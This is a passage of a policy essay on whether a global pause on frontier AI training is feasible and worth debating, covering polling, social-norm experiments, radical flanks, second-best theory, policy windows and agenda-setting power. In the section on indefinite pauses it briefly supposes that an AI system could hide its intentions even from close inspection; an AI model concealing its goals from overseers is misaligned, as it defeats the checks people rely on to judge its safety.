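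On AI, Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for this policy, so independent polls would be better evidence. In the forum discussion, the commenter who sorted the actors thought such opinions are widespread but shallow, since AI does not appear in Gallup's polls on the country's most important problems. Another participant replied that a growing number of people, including senior figures in AI and government, take the danger seriously. A pollster could test whether Americans misjudge one another's views on this subject by asking whether they support a pause and how many others they think do.

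All these surveys are about the public, while a pause depends on what two governments expect of each other. Sparkman and colleagues cite earlier research in which many congressional staffers underestimated support in their own districts for limits on carbon pollution. Politicians who make that mistake may expect to lose votes for backing a policy their voters like. But that research doesn't show that American officials underestimate how willing Chinese officials are to stop training AI.

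### Does correcting the mistake change what people do?

Sparkman and colleagues think the misperception they found could be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people who believe they are in a minority may keep quiet and stop organising. Their survey did not test this, but researchers can do so by telling some people the true level of support and seeing whether they behave differently.

*Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes a study in Saudi Arabia by the economists Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott. They found that most young married men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Men who were told the true figure became more willing to help their wives look for work. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) cites this among the studies in which revealing people's private beliefs quickly changed behaviour.

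The results for climate change are much less encouraging. For *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 3,653 people in 11 countries. They told some participants what share of people in their country believed that humans are at least partly responsible for climate change, which ranged from 71% in Indonesia to 88% in Brazil. Participants who shared this belief became very slightly more willing to express it to strangers, though the effect was so small that it may have been zero. The information did not make them more willing to change their own lives, more supportive of government action, or more confident that their fellow citizens could together prevent damage from climate change.

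In a follow-up study in Brazil, Geiger and colleagues checked whether participants had ignored the figures. People who saw the true figure gave estimates about 11 percentage points higher than those who did not, so they had learned that more of their fellow citizens agreed with them, but they mostly carried on as before.

The experiment only partly tests whether people will cooperate once they expect others to, because it corrected beliefs about what others think, not about what they would do. Someone may learn that 88% of Brazilians believe in human-caused climate change and still expect few of them to give up their cars. But other messages have had mixed results too. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* tested three messages about social norms in several countries. One increased support for climate policies, while another, which appealed to people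 to work together, reduced the number of trees participants planted.

Corrections probably work best when the fear of disapproval is the main obstacle. A Saudi husband could act on his own but was held back partly by fear of other men's disapproval, and learning their actual opinion removed that fear. A government considering a pause fears a rival's secret training run more than the rival's disapproval. It would want evidence of what the rival is doing, which a poll of Chinese citizens could not provide.

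### Does a policy's seeming impossible change what people want?

People who think AI development cannot be paused, and is therefore inevitable, may lose interest in stopping it and even come to like it. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) surveyed Americans before the presidential election between George W. Bush and Al Gore. The more likely people thought a candidate was to win, the more desirable they found his presidency, even if they supported his opponent. If attitudes to AI work the same way, a company could make the public more content with superintelligence by calling it inevitable. The election is a poor model, though, because people who would put up with a politician they oppose might still resist a technology that could kill them.

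A single message may also have little effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey experiment from March 2024 by the political scientists Anil Menon and Zhang. Some participants read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs in 2026, while others read 2030 or 2060. Those told the threat was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given 2060. The experiment varied how soon AI would arrive, not whether anyone could stop it, so it bears only indirectly on inevitability. Still, Menon concluded that Americans' beliefs about the risks of automation are "stubborn", and their beliefs about whether a pause is possible may be too.

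An experiment on an AI pause could separate the effect of seeming unpopular from the effect of seeming impossible. It could borrow the design of *Public Opinion Perceptions, Private Support, and Public Actions of US Adults*, a study of gun policy that divided 354 students into four groups. The study varied whether students saw polling data on gun owners' support for gun safety laws and, separately, whether the text presented the political system as changeable. The AI experiment could vary the polling figures and whether a text describes a treaty as achievable, then ask participants to write to their representative.

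### What talk cannot change

Talk can directly remove an obstacle only if the obstacle consists of people's expectations. Confidence in a policy will not reveal a hidden data centre or make a government give up a prize it would rather race for. Talk can help with these problems indirectly, for example by persuading someone to fund better inspections.

False optimism is also dangerous. Suppose the true chance that a rival will restrain itself is 50%, but campaigners convince a government that it is 80%. In the stag hunt, the government restrains itself, expecting an average payoff of 3.2. Its actual average payoff is 2, while racing would have given it 2.5. In a prisoner's dilemma without enforcement, the rival races and the trusting government gets nothing. A country in the lead faces a similar danger in Roussel and colleagues' model, because a laggard that cares less about catastrophe may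 see the leader's pause as a chance to overtake.

A weak treaty could create false optimism on a larger scale. The forum commenter feared a world in which AI development was officially illegal while the American and Chinese governments ran well-funded secret programmes, and thought this would probably be worse than no pause. Another participant answered that people could also clone humans in secret, yet bans on human cloning have probably reduced it. This is a fair point about bans in general, but states have much less reason to cheat on a cloning ban because cloning gives them no military advantage.

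Sceptics therefore shouldn't hide their doubts to improve a pause's chances, because a government deciding whether to stop needs an honest estimate of what its rival will do. But sceptics can state their doubts in a way that does less to confirm them. "China will never stop" implies that nothing American officials do will make a difference. "China will not stop while it expects us to continue" may be just as pessimistic about this year, but it identifies something those officials could try to change. They could start with a conditional offer to pause. The government making the offer would lose little if its rival refused, because it would not yet have stopped training.

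## When is an unlikely policy worth the time spent debating it?

Officials can make a conditional offer to pause without stopping any training, but drafting it, arguing over its terms and defending it to voters all take time they could spend on something else. One premise of the argument for leaving a global pause out of debate is that this time would do more good elsewhere. People can roughly test that premise by comparing what a debate adds with what the same time could achieve elsewhere.

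A debate's benefit is the change it makes to the policy's chance of adoption, multiplied by the policy's value. Its costs are the time spent, any harm to the chances of rival policies, and any increase in the risk that governments adopt a bad partial version. As a formula:

net gain = (Δp × V) − T − (Δq × W) − (Δr × B)

- Δp is the rise in the policy's chance of adoption, and V is its value if adopted.
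- T is the value of what people would otherwise have done with the time.
- Δq is the fall in a rival policy's chance of adoption, and W is the rival's value.
- Δr is the rise in the chance of a bad version, and B is the harm it would do.

The table shows three cases with invented numbers. In each, debating a policy worth 1,000 units raises its chance from 1% to 1.5% and takes time worth 2 units. The rival policy is worth 100 units and starts with a 40% chance.

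| Case | Policy | Time | Rival | Bad version | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival falls to 38% | +5 | −2 | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| The rival falls to 35% | +5 | −2 | −5 | 0 | −2 |
| The rival falls to 38%, and the risk of a bad version costing 500 units rises by 0.2 points | +5 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The formula does not include the starting chance of 1%, so lifting a policy from 1% to 1.5% is worth as much as lifting an equally valuable policy from 40% to 40.5%. A low starting chance matters indirectly, because it may limit how much a debate can add. If debate always multiplied a policy's chance by one and a half, for example, a policy that started at 0.1% would gain only 0.05 percentage points. That gain is worth half a unit, which is less than the value of the time spent.

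People who think a pause would be harmful can use the same formula. If a pause is worth −1,000 units to them, a debate that lowers its chance from 1% to 0.5% is worth 5 units. Someone who is unsure whether a pause would be good also has a reason to want a debate, if debates tend to move people towards the better view.

The value of time spent on debate depends on whose time it is, and is much lower for a law professor than for the Senate. It's easy to count the loss of this time twice. If officials would otherwise have spent the same hours promoting a rival policy, the loss should be counted either as lost time or as a loss to the rival policy, but not both.

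No one has measured these quantities for a global pause, but there is evidence from other policies about whether each effect exists and roughly how large it is.

### Can debate make a radical policy more acceptable?

Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, an American think tank, argued that the public regards only some policies as acceptable at any given time. This range, now called the Overton window, can move as advocates defend ideas outside it. On this view, politicians mostly choose policies within the window, so arguing for an unpopular policy today can make it an option for them later.

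Some activists instead conclude that they should demand something extreme so that a lesser demand looks moderate. *The myth of the Overton Window*, an article on the Slow Boring site, accepts Overton's original idea but rejects this tactic because it encourages people to make bad arguments for policies they could not defend. The formula gives another reason for caution, since anyone who demands a policy they think is harmful has to count the chance of getting it.

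A political scientist tested the tactic in six survey experiments, adding an extreme option to the moderate policies that some American respondents were considering. The extreme option made the moderate policy on the same side look more centrist, and support for that policy rose. But the respondents' own views on the issues did not measurably shift. If people react to AI policies in the same way, talk of a full pause would make a speed limit look more reasonable without making a pause more popular. Supporters of a speed limit would then gain from the debate, so the rival's term in the formula would become a benefit.

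Debate might still win converts over a longer period than a survey covers. Roussel and colleagues think the danger of AI went from a fringe concern to a mainstream political priority in under three years. They list the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, the statement on extinction risk that followed two months later, President Biden's executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and the safety institutes that Britain and the United States then founded. This sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that the letter caused what came after, because AI systems were improving quickly throughout and officials could see that for themselves. None of these measures was a pause, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. If the letter had an effect, it mostly helped more modest policies.

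Gains in support can also fade. In *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, Fang and Innocenti (2024) surveyed 2,688 Americans and showed some of them videos that explained a carbon tax that returns its revenue to the public, corrected mistaken beliefs about what other people think of climate action, or did both. Support rose at first, but the increase disappeared within several months. In a large survey experiment in Germany, learning about more ambitious climate policies even made people less supportive, especially when the text emphasised rising carbon prices. Similarly, a long debate about a pause would draw voters' attention to its drawbacks.

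So Δp could be negative, and a single burst of publicity probably does little for it either way.

### Do radicals help or hurt moderates?

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. A radical flank might help moderates by making them look reasonable, or harm them by association. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments with 2,772 people to test which happens and whether a group's aims or its methods cause it.

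In the climate experiment, participants read about a group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, others that it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Separately, the researchers varied whether the group was said to hold peaceful marches or to damage the property of fossil fuel companies and throw stones at their employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. Average support for the moderate group was 73.2 after people read about the violent methods and 69.3 after they read about the peaceful ones. The first group's aims made no significant difference to that support.

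The other experiment, on animal rights, had a similar result. It also measured support for the first group itself, which averaged 4.46 when the group wanted better conditions on farms and 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animals. The extreme demand therefore greatly reduced support for the group, without significantly raising support for the moderates.

A campaign for a global pause is radical mainly in its aims, so these experiments give little reason to expect it to help or harm supporters of milder rules. This fits poorly with the survey experiments in which extreme policies helped moderate ones, possibly because people were comparing policies in those surveys but judging groups of activists here. Either way, the effects are modest.

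Simpson and colleagues point out that their design favours a positive result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast easy to see. In real politics, opponents can also persuade the public that moderates and radicals are the same people.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* examined 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 readers' comments about the moderate group Fridays for Future and the more radical Last Generation. When coverage of Last Generation's protests increased, support for Fridays for Future rose briefly in news articles and in comments at left-leaning outlets, but fell in comments at right-leaning ones. This pattern did not appear over longer periods. If the same happens with AI, moderates would gain support mostly from people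 who already sympathise with them.

Radical methods have other drawbacks. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, six experiments on movements including animal rights and opposition to abortion found that extreme protests made people identify less with the cause. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* notes that several countries have responded to climate activism with stricter protest laws. These are reasons to hesitate before blockading a data centre, but they have little bearing on whether a ministry should study a treaty.

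### Do easy policies crowd out hard ones?

The best experiments on whether one policy distracts from another suggest the greater danger may be that measures that could pass will distract from a pause. People who want to keep a pause out of debate often worry about the opposite, that it will distract from those measures.

In a series of experiments, Americans imagined that they were policymakers deciding on a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could also choose a "green nudge", either alone or with the tax, which would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. In the first experiment, 70% would introduce the tax when it was the only option, but only 55% when the nudge was also available. In a later experiment that stressed the tax's cost to consumers, adding the nudge reduced support for the tax from 45% to 26%. Offering a nudge to save for retirement did not reduce support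 in this way, so participants were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

Support for the nudge stayed at about 86% whether or not people considered the tax first. Deciding on the nudge first reduced support for the tax even among people with policy expertise. Among alumni of a public policy school, 76% supported the tax if they considered it first, compared with 59% if they had already decided on the nudge.

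The researchers suggest that a cheap policy offers false hope of solving the problem without much sacrifice. In their last experiment, telling people how little the nudge would achieve stopped it from reducing support for the tax. Support for the tax was 60% when the nudge came first and 72% when people also learned the nudge's limits. Learning those limits didn't change how much people liked the nudge.

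By analogy, an incident hotline between Washington and Beijing could make a pause seem less necessary, while discussing a pause might not harm the hotline. A supporter of both could reduce the danger by saying plainly that a hotline does not limit training. However, participants made only hypothetical choices and could approve as many policies as they liked, whereas legislators have limited hours and limited favours to trade. A senator who spends hers on a pause may have none left for a bill on testing, whatever the public thinks of either.

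Critics have long complained that talk of AI causing human extinction draws attention away from biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while a control group read none. The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second of the three studies, people who saw the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result did not recur in the larger third study.

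People can apparently worry more about one danger without worrying less about others. But Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions after people saw a few headlines. The complaint was also partly about where money and officials' time go, which surveys of the public can't measure. In the worked example, a rival's fall from 40% to 35% seems too pessimistic if the policies compete for public support, but it may be quite realistic if they compete for time on a crowded legislative calendar.

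### When half a pause is worse than none

Even if a complete pause would be good, a partial one might not be. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed why in 1956 with their theory of the second best. When the best outcome requires several conditions and one of them cannot be met, meeting as many of the others as possible is not always the best remaining choice, and it can make things worse.

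Suppose a factory with a monopoly pollutes a river. The monopoly keeps prices high, so the factory sells less and pollutes less than competing firms would. If the government cannot tax the pollution, breaking up the monopoly may do more harm than good, even though the ideal outcome would include both competition and clean water.

A pause also has several conditions. Suppose there are just two: a limit on training, and inspections to check that states observe it. The values in the table are again invented.

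| | No limit on training | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|
| No inspections | 0 | −500 |
| Inspections | +50 | +1,000 |

Adding the limit is worth 950 units with inspections but does 500 units of harm without them, so the order in which governments act matters. Governments that admit inspectors first are never worse off than when they began, even if talks on the limit later fail. If they announce the limit first and cannot agree on inspections, they get the worst outcome in the table.

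A limit without inspections might do harm because careful companies and states would obey it while others carried on in secret. The forum commenter who feared such secret programmes also worried that the public would then see less of what AI can do and might never become alarmed enough to demand a strong pause. The commenter would rather slow research down for now and build up chip controls and monitoring, hoping that people would come to support a real pause as AI became more powerful.

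This plan depends on governments learning from events before it is too late. Waiting also makes inspections harder, since training becomes more efficient each year and inspectors would have smaller sites to find. Weak agreements sometimes grow, however. The Montreal Protocol began with 8 chemicals, and its members could keep adding to the list partly because the treaty had already brought them together to review the evidence. A bare promise to stop training would not bring governments together in this way.

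Under Lipsey and Lancaster's theory, a weak pause could be better or worse than no pause. People have to compare particular versions to find out, so the worry about weak pauses is a reason to discuss pauses in more detail. A government can also reduce the risk of a bad version by stating in advance which compromises it would refuse.

### The pause that never ends

A pause could also go wrong by lasting too long. In 2023 a critic of pause campaigns estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI with no fixed end date, delaying it by more than ten years. He was unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad, but thought an indefinite one would probably do more harm than good, and that campaigning for a brief pause could lead to an indefinite one.

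He gave several reasons why a temporary pause might become permanent. If companies had to prove that a system was safe before resuming, they might not manage it for decades, because a system could hide its intentions even from close inspection. Other groups, such as workers afraid for their jobs, might want to keep the ban. And if everyone expected companies to train much more powerful models as soon as the ban ended, governments might be afraid to lift it.

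Both outcomes have happened before. Biologists halted some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 but soon resumed them under new rules, and the American government paused funding for certain research into making viruses more dangerous from 2014 to 2017. As examples of the other outcome, the critic cites the moratorium on nuclear tests that began in 1958 and Germany's three-month shutdown of some of its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

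Both of his examples are weaker than they look. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, so the moratorium had collapsed two years before governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Germany did close all its reactors, the last in 2023, but in 2002 it had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power. The government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima, and the accident made it return to the older policy. These cases show that a pause can help bring about a permanent ban when many people already want one.

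The critic was mainly concerned about what a long pause would require. He estimated that 10²⁴ operations, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs, cost about $1 million in 2023. On one estimate of the human brain's computing power, that many operations might eventually be enough to train an AI with human-level abilities. As chips and methods improved, more and more people could afford to train one, and he thought only a worldwide police state could stop them all. Even if a ban made chips about ten times as expensive, ordinary hardware progress might cancel the increase within a decade. But that assumes chips would keep improving at their usual rate during a ban, which is doubtful if the same treaty controls the few factories that make them.

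In the discussion that followed, another participant replied that states would almost certainly rather end a pause than accept such surveillance. If so, a very long pause would probably fail. The critic answered that about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, so nobody should treat oppressive government as a remote possibility. Both have a point, since American voters would probably reject constant surveillance, but a government that already practises it might welcome a pause as an excuse to continue.

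People can allow for this risk by lowering the value they assign to a pause. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a temporary pause is worth 1,000 units and an indefinite one −2,000, and that a fifth of pauses become indefinite. A pause is then worth 400 units on average. Raising its chance by half a percentage point gains only 2 units, less than the 4 units lost in time and harm to the rival in the first case above. If better drafting cuts the share that become indefinite to one in twenty, the average value rises to 850 units and the gain to 4.25, slightly more than the loss. A clause like Finke's, under which the pause lapses unless its members extend it, could therefore determine whether the proposal is worth promoting.

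Someone who accepts the critic's estimate of a 10% or greater chance of a long, open-ended restriction can hardly dismiss restraint as too unlikely to discuss. If the estimate is right, the restriction's terms deserve considerable attention now, especially from people who fear them.

### Plans for a crisis

A policy's chance of adoption changes from year to year. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that a government acts on an issue when officials see a problem at the same time as somebody has a workable proposal and the political mood is favourable. He called such a moment a policy window. Windows tend to close quickly, so advocates who start drafting after one opens are usually too late.

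The economist Milton Friedman made a similar observation in 1982. He wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He saw his job as developing alternatives and keeping them available until the politically impossible became politically inevitable. This had happened with one of his own proposals. In a 1953 essay, he argued that governments should let the market set exchange rates, although the major Western economies were committed to fixed ones. The fixed-rate system broke down in the early 1970s, and by 1973 the main currencies were floating. His essay didn't cause the breakdown, and governments had few other options left, but economists had by then spent twenty years working out how floating rates would behave.

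Preparation can be valuable even when nothing could pass today. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI disaster in the next five years that frightens governments without destroying their ability to act. If there would then be a 20% chance that they adopt a pause with a finished plan available, but only a 10% chance without one, the plan raises the overall chance of a pause by one percentage point. For a policy worth 1,000 units, that is a gain of 10, twice the gain in the first example. These numbers are invented too, but they show why a forecast that no government will sign this year is a weak reason not to write a draft.

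A crisis can also produce bad policy. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, fear that a political backlash against AI could lead to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. They do not propose a pause, and they are not certain that the benefits of even slowing AI would outweigh the drawbacks. Yet they want the American government to prepare now, because otherwise the kind of slowdown they prefer would be impossible if it became necessary. In their version, if automated research passed a danger threshold, the government would consider incentives for companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

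Fist and colleagues recommend giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, at least $84 million a year. They also recommend creating a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy to build and test verification tools. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on such tools. They warn that without better tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, because governments would have no way to limit only the most dangerous work.

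Verification research would help a speed limit, a testing agreement and a full pause, so supporters of all three could fund it together. It is therefore not a case of a radical policy taking resources from modest ones.

Plans go out of date. A treaty that sets its limit in operations or numbers of chips needs new figures every year or two as training becomes more efficient. Keeping a draft ready therefore takes continuing work, but only a small amount, since a few dozen specialists can revise it without using any of a parliament's time until adoption becomes feasible. Advocacy is harder to do in advance, since Fang and Innocenti's results suggest that much of the public support won in a quiet year would be gone by the time of a crisis.

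### Tiny chances of enormous gains

A weakness of the formula is that high enough stakes make almost any amount of debate seem justified. If preventing human extinction is worth a billion units, a debate that raises the chance of preventing it by one in ten million has an expected value of 100 units. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but however small a chance you give his story, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Advocates of any policy could similarly make debating it look worthwhile by describing a terrible enough disaster that it might prevent.

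High stakes usually increase the potential losses from a debate as well as the gains. If a pause matters because AI might kill everyone, then research on making AI safe matters for the same reason, and so does any risk that a badly designed pause makes the disaster more likely. If both policies in the second case of the first table, where the rival fell to 35%, were a thousand times as valuable, the debate would gain 5,000 units but lose 5,000 through harm to the rival and 2 for the time spent. The net result would still be −2. Enormous stakes make the time spent negligible, but they don't show that a pause is a better use of effort than its rivals.

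The other difficulty is that nobody has evidence that would distinguish a debate that raises a policy's chances by one in ten million from one that lowers them by the same amount. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon suggested treating any chance below one in 10,000 as zero. That rule would block arguments that rely on a tiny chance of preventing a huge catastrophe, but it fails when many small contributions add up. If each of 20,000 engineers skipped a safety check because his own check had only a one in 20,000 chance of preventing a disaster, the disaster would become much more likely. It is more sensible to ask advocates how their debate would change the outcome. The size of the catastrophe doesn't answer that question, but others can examine an answer such as "Inspectors will need a tool that nobody has built, and this project would build it."

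A 1% chance is far higher than the chance in Pascal's mugging. Homeowners reasonably insure against fires that have a yearly chance of well under 1%. No reliable estimate exists of the chance of a global pause, or of how far debate could raise that chance. A ministry or foundation could start with a few months of study to find out which obstacles could be reduced, and spend more only if it found some.

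## Who decides which policies are feasible enough to discuss?

A ministry can study a global pause for a few months only if somebody puts it on the agenda. The argument for leaving a pause out of debate depends on the assumption that a person who judges it infeasible may keep it off everyone's agenda. That assumption could be false even if the person is right, because correctly judging a policy's chances doesn't give anyone the authority to stop others from discussing it.

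### Power over the agenda

Many political scientists once measured power by looking at who got their way when a government made a decision. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this overlooks the disputes that never reach a decision. In a 1962 article, quoted by Carpenter (2023) in *Agenda Democracy*, they argued that people also exercise power when they help confine public debate to issues that are "comparatively innocuous" to them.

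A year later, Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, called this "nondecision-making" and distinguished it from deciding not to act. If no minister proposes a pause because all of them expect ridicule, there is no decision to examine, as there would be if the cabinet had discussed a pause and rejected it. Bachrach and Baratz's example comes from a study of a small American town given the pseudonym Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances but kept quiet because they knew that the town's leaders held rural values, that few of those leaders were professionals, and that the town settled its affairs by unanimous vote.

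Bachrach and Baratz argue that researchers can study an issue that was never debated by finding the grievance and the customs and institutions that keep people from raising it. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises them for failing to separate covert control from a general bias in the community. Covert control and general bias call for different remedies. If a company had privately asked a committee chair to drop the subject of a pause, journalists could expose the request. But if officials merely fear sounding naive, there is no culprit to expose, and it would help more to give somebody the job of considering a pause.

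Calling a policy infeasible is well suited to keeping it off the agenda because it requires no argument against the policy's merits. People who say a policy would do harm have to describe the harm, which gives supporters something to answer. If they say instead that it will never happen, they can end the discussion while professing sympathy for the goal.

Officials may also censor themselves. Bachrach and Baratz borrow the "rule of anticipated reactions" from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. If a president sends Congress only bills it is likely to accept, all of them may pass, but this doesn't show he has power over Congress. Similarly, an adviser who expects the president to dislike a pause may leave it out of the briefing. The president then never has to reject it, and nobody learns whether the adviser was right.

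People also accept claims of infeasibility because they trust the speaker. Bachrach and Baratz say that a speaker has authority when listeners believe he could support his words with reasons that make sense to them. If he has no such reasons, his authority is "false". When an expert says that nobody could enforce a pause, most people cannot check the claim themselves. It is sensible for them to defer if the expert could name the obstacle and the evidence for it, which they can find out by asking him.

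### Dahl's condition

In *On Democracy*, the political theorist Robert Dahl (1998) explains why fair votes are not enough for democracy. He imagines writing a constitution for an association whose members consider themselves equally qualified to govern it. They will need equal votes and equal opportunities to make their views known and to learn about the alternatives. Suppose the largest property owners propose a constitution that provides all of this but lets members discuss and vote only on matters that an executive committee has placed on the agenda, and only the largest property owners may sit on that committee. The owners could then be fairly confident that the association would never act against their interests, however freely its members voted.

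Dahl therefore adds the condition that the members alone must be able to decide how matters reach the agenda and, if they choose, which matters do. The democratic process is then "never closed", because members can always reopen a policy. According to *Demos (a)kurios?* (Landauer 2023), ancient Greek democrats and elite theorists also thought that democracy required citizens to have widespread power to set the agenda as well as to decide.

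Suppose experts replace the property owners on the committee and exclude only the proposals they judge infeasible. Their motive is better, but a member who thinks they are mistaken is just as unable to get a proposal debated. Dahl's condition allows experts to screen proposals as long as members can overrule them, because it requires that members keep final control. He also accepts that members can learn about the alternatives only "within reasonable limits as to time", so he doesn't require them to debate every proposal.

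The condition is hard to apply to a treaty, because Americans and Chinese do not belong to one association with one agenda. People in countries that build no frontier AI would also live with the results of a pause or a race, but they have no vote in either country. Within the United States, though, the condition implies that neither a president nor a panel of experts should have the final say on whether Congress and the public may consider a pause.

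People outside a government can use petitions to reopen its agenda. Carpenter describes how opponents of slavery in Britain, the British West Indies and the United States petitioned legislatures to take up the issue, which many people had assumed legislatures could not or should not do. From 1836 to 1844 the US House of Representatives had rules that set such petitions aside without debate. Many of the signers were women, who couldn't vote. Petitions alone did not end slavery, but Carpenter notes that the Republican Party of the 1850s formed around issues that antislavery campaigners had raised and the older parties had kept out of debate.

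### When the speaker could simply agree

People gain the most power from calling a policy infeasible when their own refusal is the obstacle. An American president who says that Washington will never agree to a pause is announcing what he intends to do, while an official in Singapore who says the same thing is reporting a fact, which Carey would let her plan around.

One way to tell the cases apart is to replace "it will never happen" with "I will not agree to it". When the president is speaking, the second sentence is more accurate, and people can then ask him why. He may have good reasons. Ron (2025) points out in *Political Feasibility: An Interpretive Approach* that in a democracy, other people's unwillingness can be an external constraint on a shared goal or a sign that the goal has limits. If many Americans don't want a pause, its supporters should consider whether those people have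 noticed something wrong with it. But supporters can find that out only if opponents state their objections.

Many people share the power to approve a policy with others. The US Senate can approve a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present vote for it, so 34 of the 100 can block one. A senator who calls a pause treaty infeasible because her colleagues would oppose it may be right about them. But if 34 senators withhold their support because they expect the treaty to fail, their own decisions prevent it from passing.

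A powerful person can also make a proposal infeasible by changing it. Carpenter recounts how Senator Chauncey Depew of New York slowed a constitutional amendment for the popular election of senators by combining it with federal enforcement of voting rights, which Southern senators would not accept. If Depew sincerely wanted both, he was widening the debate. More realistically, he was removing an option on which much of the public wanted a simple vote. An opponent of a pause could similarly insist on terms that China was sure to refuse, then cite the refusal as proof that no pause was possible.

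### Do the powerful decide what seems feasible?

Englund and Lanneborn, in *Feasibility, Epistemic Injustice and the Political Practice*, make a broader objection to excluding infeasible proposals from democratic deliberation. It relies on the idea of epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people in their capacity as knowers, for example by believing them less because of prejudice. The argument has two steps:

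1. Because epistemic injustice exists, people's judgments of political feasibility are systematically wrong.
2. Excluding proposals on the basis of those judgments organises debate around the proposals of powerful groups, and so reinforces their power.

Englund and Lanneborn conclude that philosophers should study how people use feasibility claims in practice, so that the claims don't become "a tool for the powerful". Their paper was a contribution to a conference of the European Consortium for Political Research, which offers full papers to participants. Only the abstract appears to be public, and in it they assert the first step of their argument without giving evidence.

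Other research supports part of that step. Schmidt (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Deliberative Mini Publics*, explains that members of marginalised groups are often heard and believed less even when they are in the room. Pottle, in *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation*, argues that fair rules of debate don't fully solve the problem, because the concepts speakers use may mostly reflect the views of advantaged groups. *Expressive Epistemic Injustice* describes a failure more relevant to forecasts, in which people's stated preferences don't reflect their own values and beliefs, partly because powerful actors manipulate public discussion. An official who judges a policy's chances from those preferences could be misled. The paper also finds that deliberation among citizens can correct this failure, which is a reason not to exclude a policy from it too early.

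None of this shows that judgments of feasibility are systematically wrong. They would be only if the people who are ignored knew something relevant to feasibility and the errors from ignoring them leaned in one direction.

Many eighteenth-century scholars wrongly thought it impossible for stones to fall from the sky, partly because they distrusted the people who had seen it happen and put their reports down to popular superstition. In 1768 people working in the fields near Lucé, in France, saw a stone fall. The Paris Academy of Sciences asked three members, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, to examine it, and they concluded that it had not fallen from the sky. Opinion changed decisively only after 1803, when the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot investigated another fall, at L'Aigle, and took the local witnesses seriously. One case can't show how common such errors are, and in other cases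 scholars were right to be dismissive.

The first step also depends on what feasibility means. If a rich lobby can block any bill it dislikes, a forecast that such a bill will fail is accurate, however unjust the reason. Inequality may even make such forecasts easier. Englund and Lanneborn's claim is more plausible if feasibility means what people could achieve if they tried, because a dismissed group may know of a workable method.

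Part of the second step holds even if the first fails. When a legislature refuses to discuss a bill because a lobby would block it, the lobby has prevented a debate as well as a law, and the public may never learn who was responsible.

Unequal credibility doesn't clearly favour one side in the debate over an AI pause, since the supporters of restraint include eminent computer scientists. Unequal access to information may matter more. AI companies know better than anyone how they use their chips, and governments need this knowledge to judge whether inspectors could verify a pause. The European Community similarly relied on a few chemical manufacturers for information before the Montreal Protocol. But the AI companies don't all take the same position, since several of their leaders now support a slowdown.

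### Why somebody has to screen

Members of the US Congress introduce well over 10,000 bills in each two-year term. Debating 10,000 bills for an hour each, at 40 hours every week, would take almost five years. Congress must therefore ignore most bills, and a legislature that refused to choose which bills to debate would leave the choice to whoever had the staff and money to push their own forward. Carpenter wants more democratic agendas but accepts that they may have limits, and wants scholars to work out what democratic limits would look like.

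Specialists are also often right. In 1775 the same Paris Academy announced that it would no longer examine perpetual-motion machines or solutions to three ancient geometrical problems, including squaring the circle. This saved its members a great deal of time, although mathematicians did not prove until the following century that the three problems cannot be solved with ruler and compass. Many of the inventors and amateurs were outsiders with little credibility, like the witnesses at Lucé, but unlike those witnesses, they were wrong.

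John Kingdon's account of policy windows rests largely on interviews with people in and around the American government. He found that specialists screen ideas long before politicians vote on them. Congressional staff, civil servants, academics and lobbyists discuss many proposals, but few survive. The survivors tend to be technically feasible, meaning somebody has worked out the details and other specialists believe the idea would work. They also tend to fit the specialists' values and to seem likely to fit the budget and be acceptable to the public and politicians.

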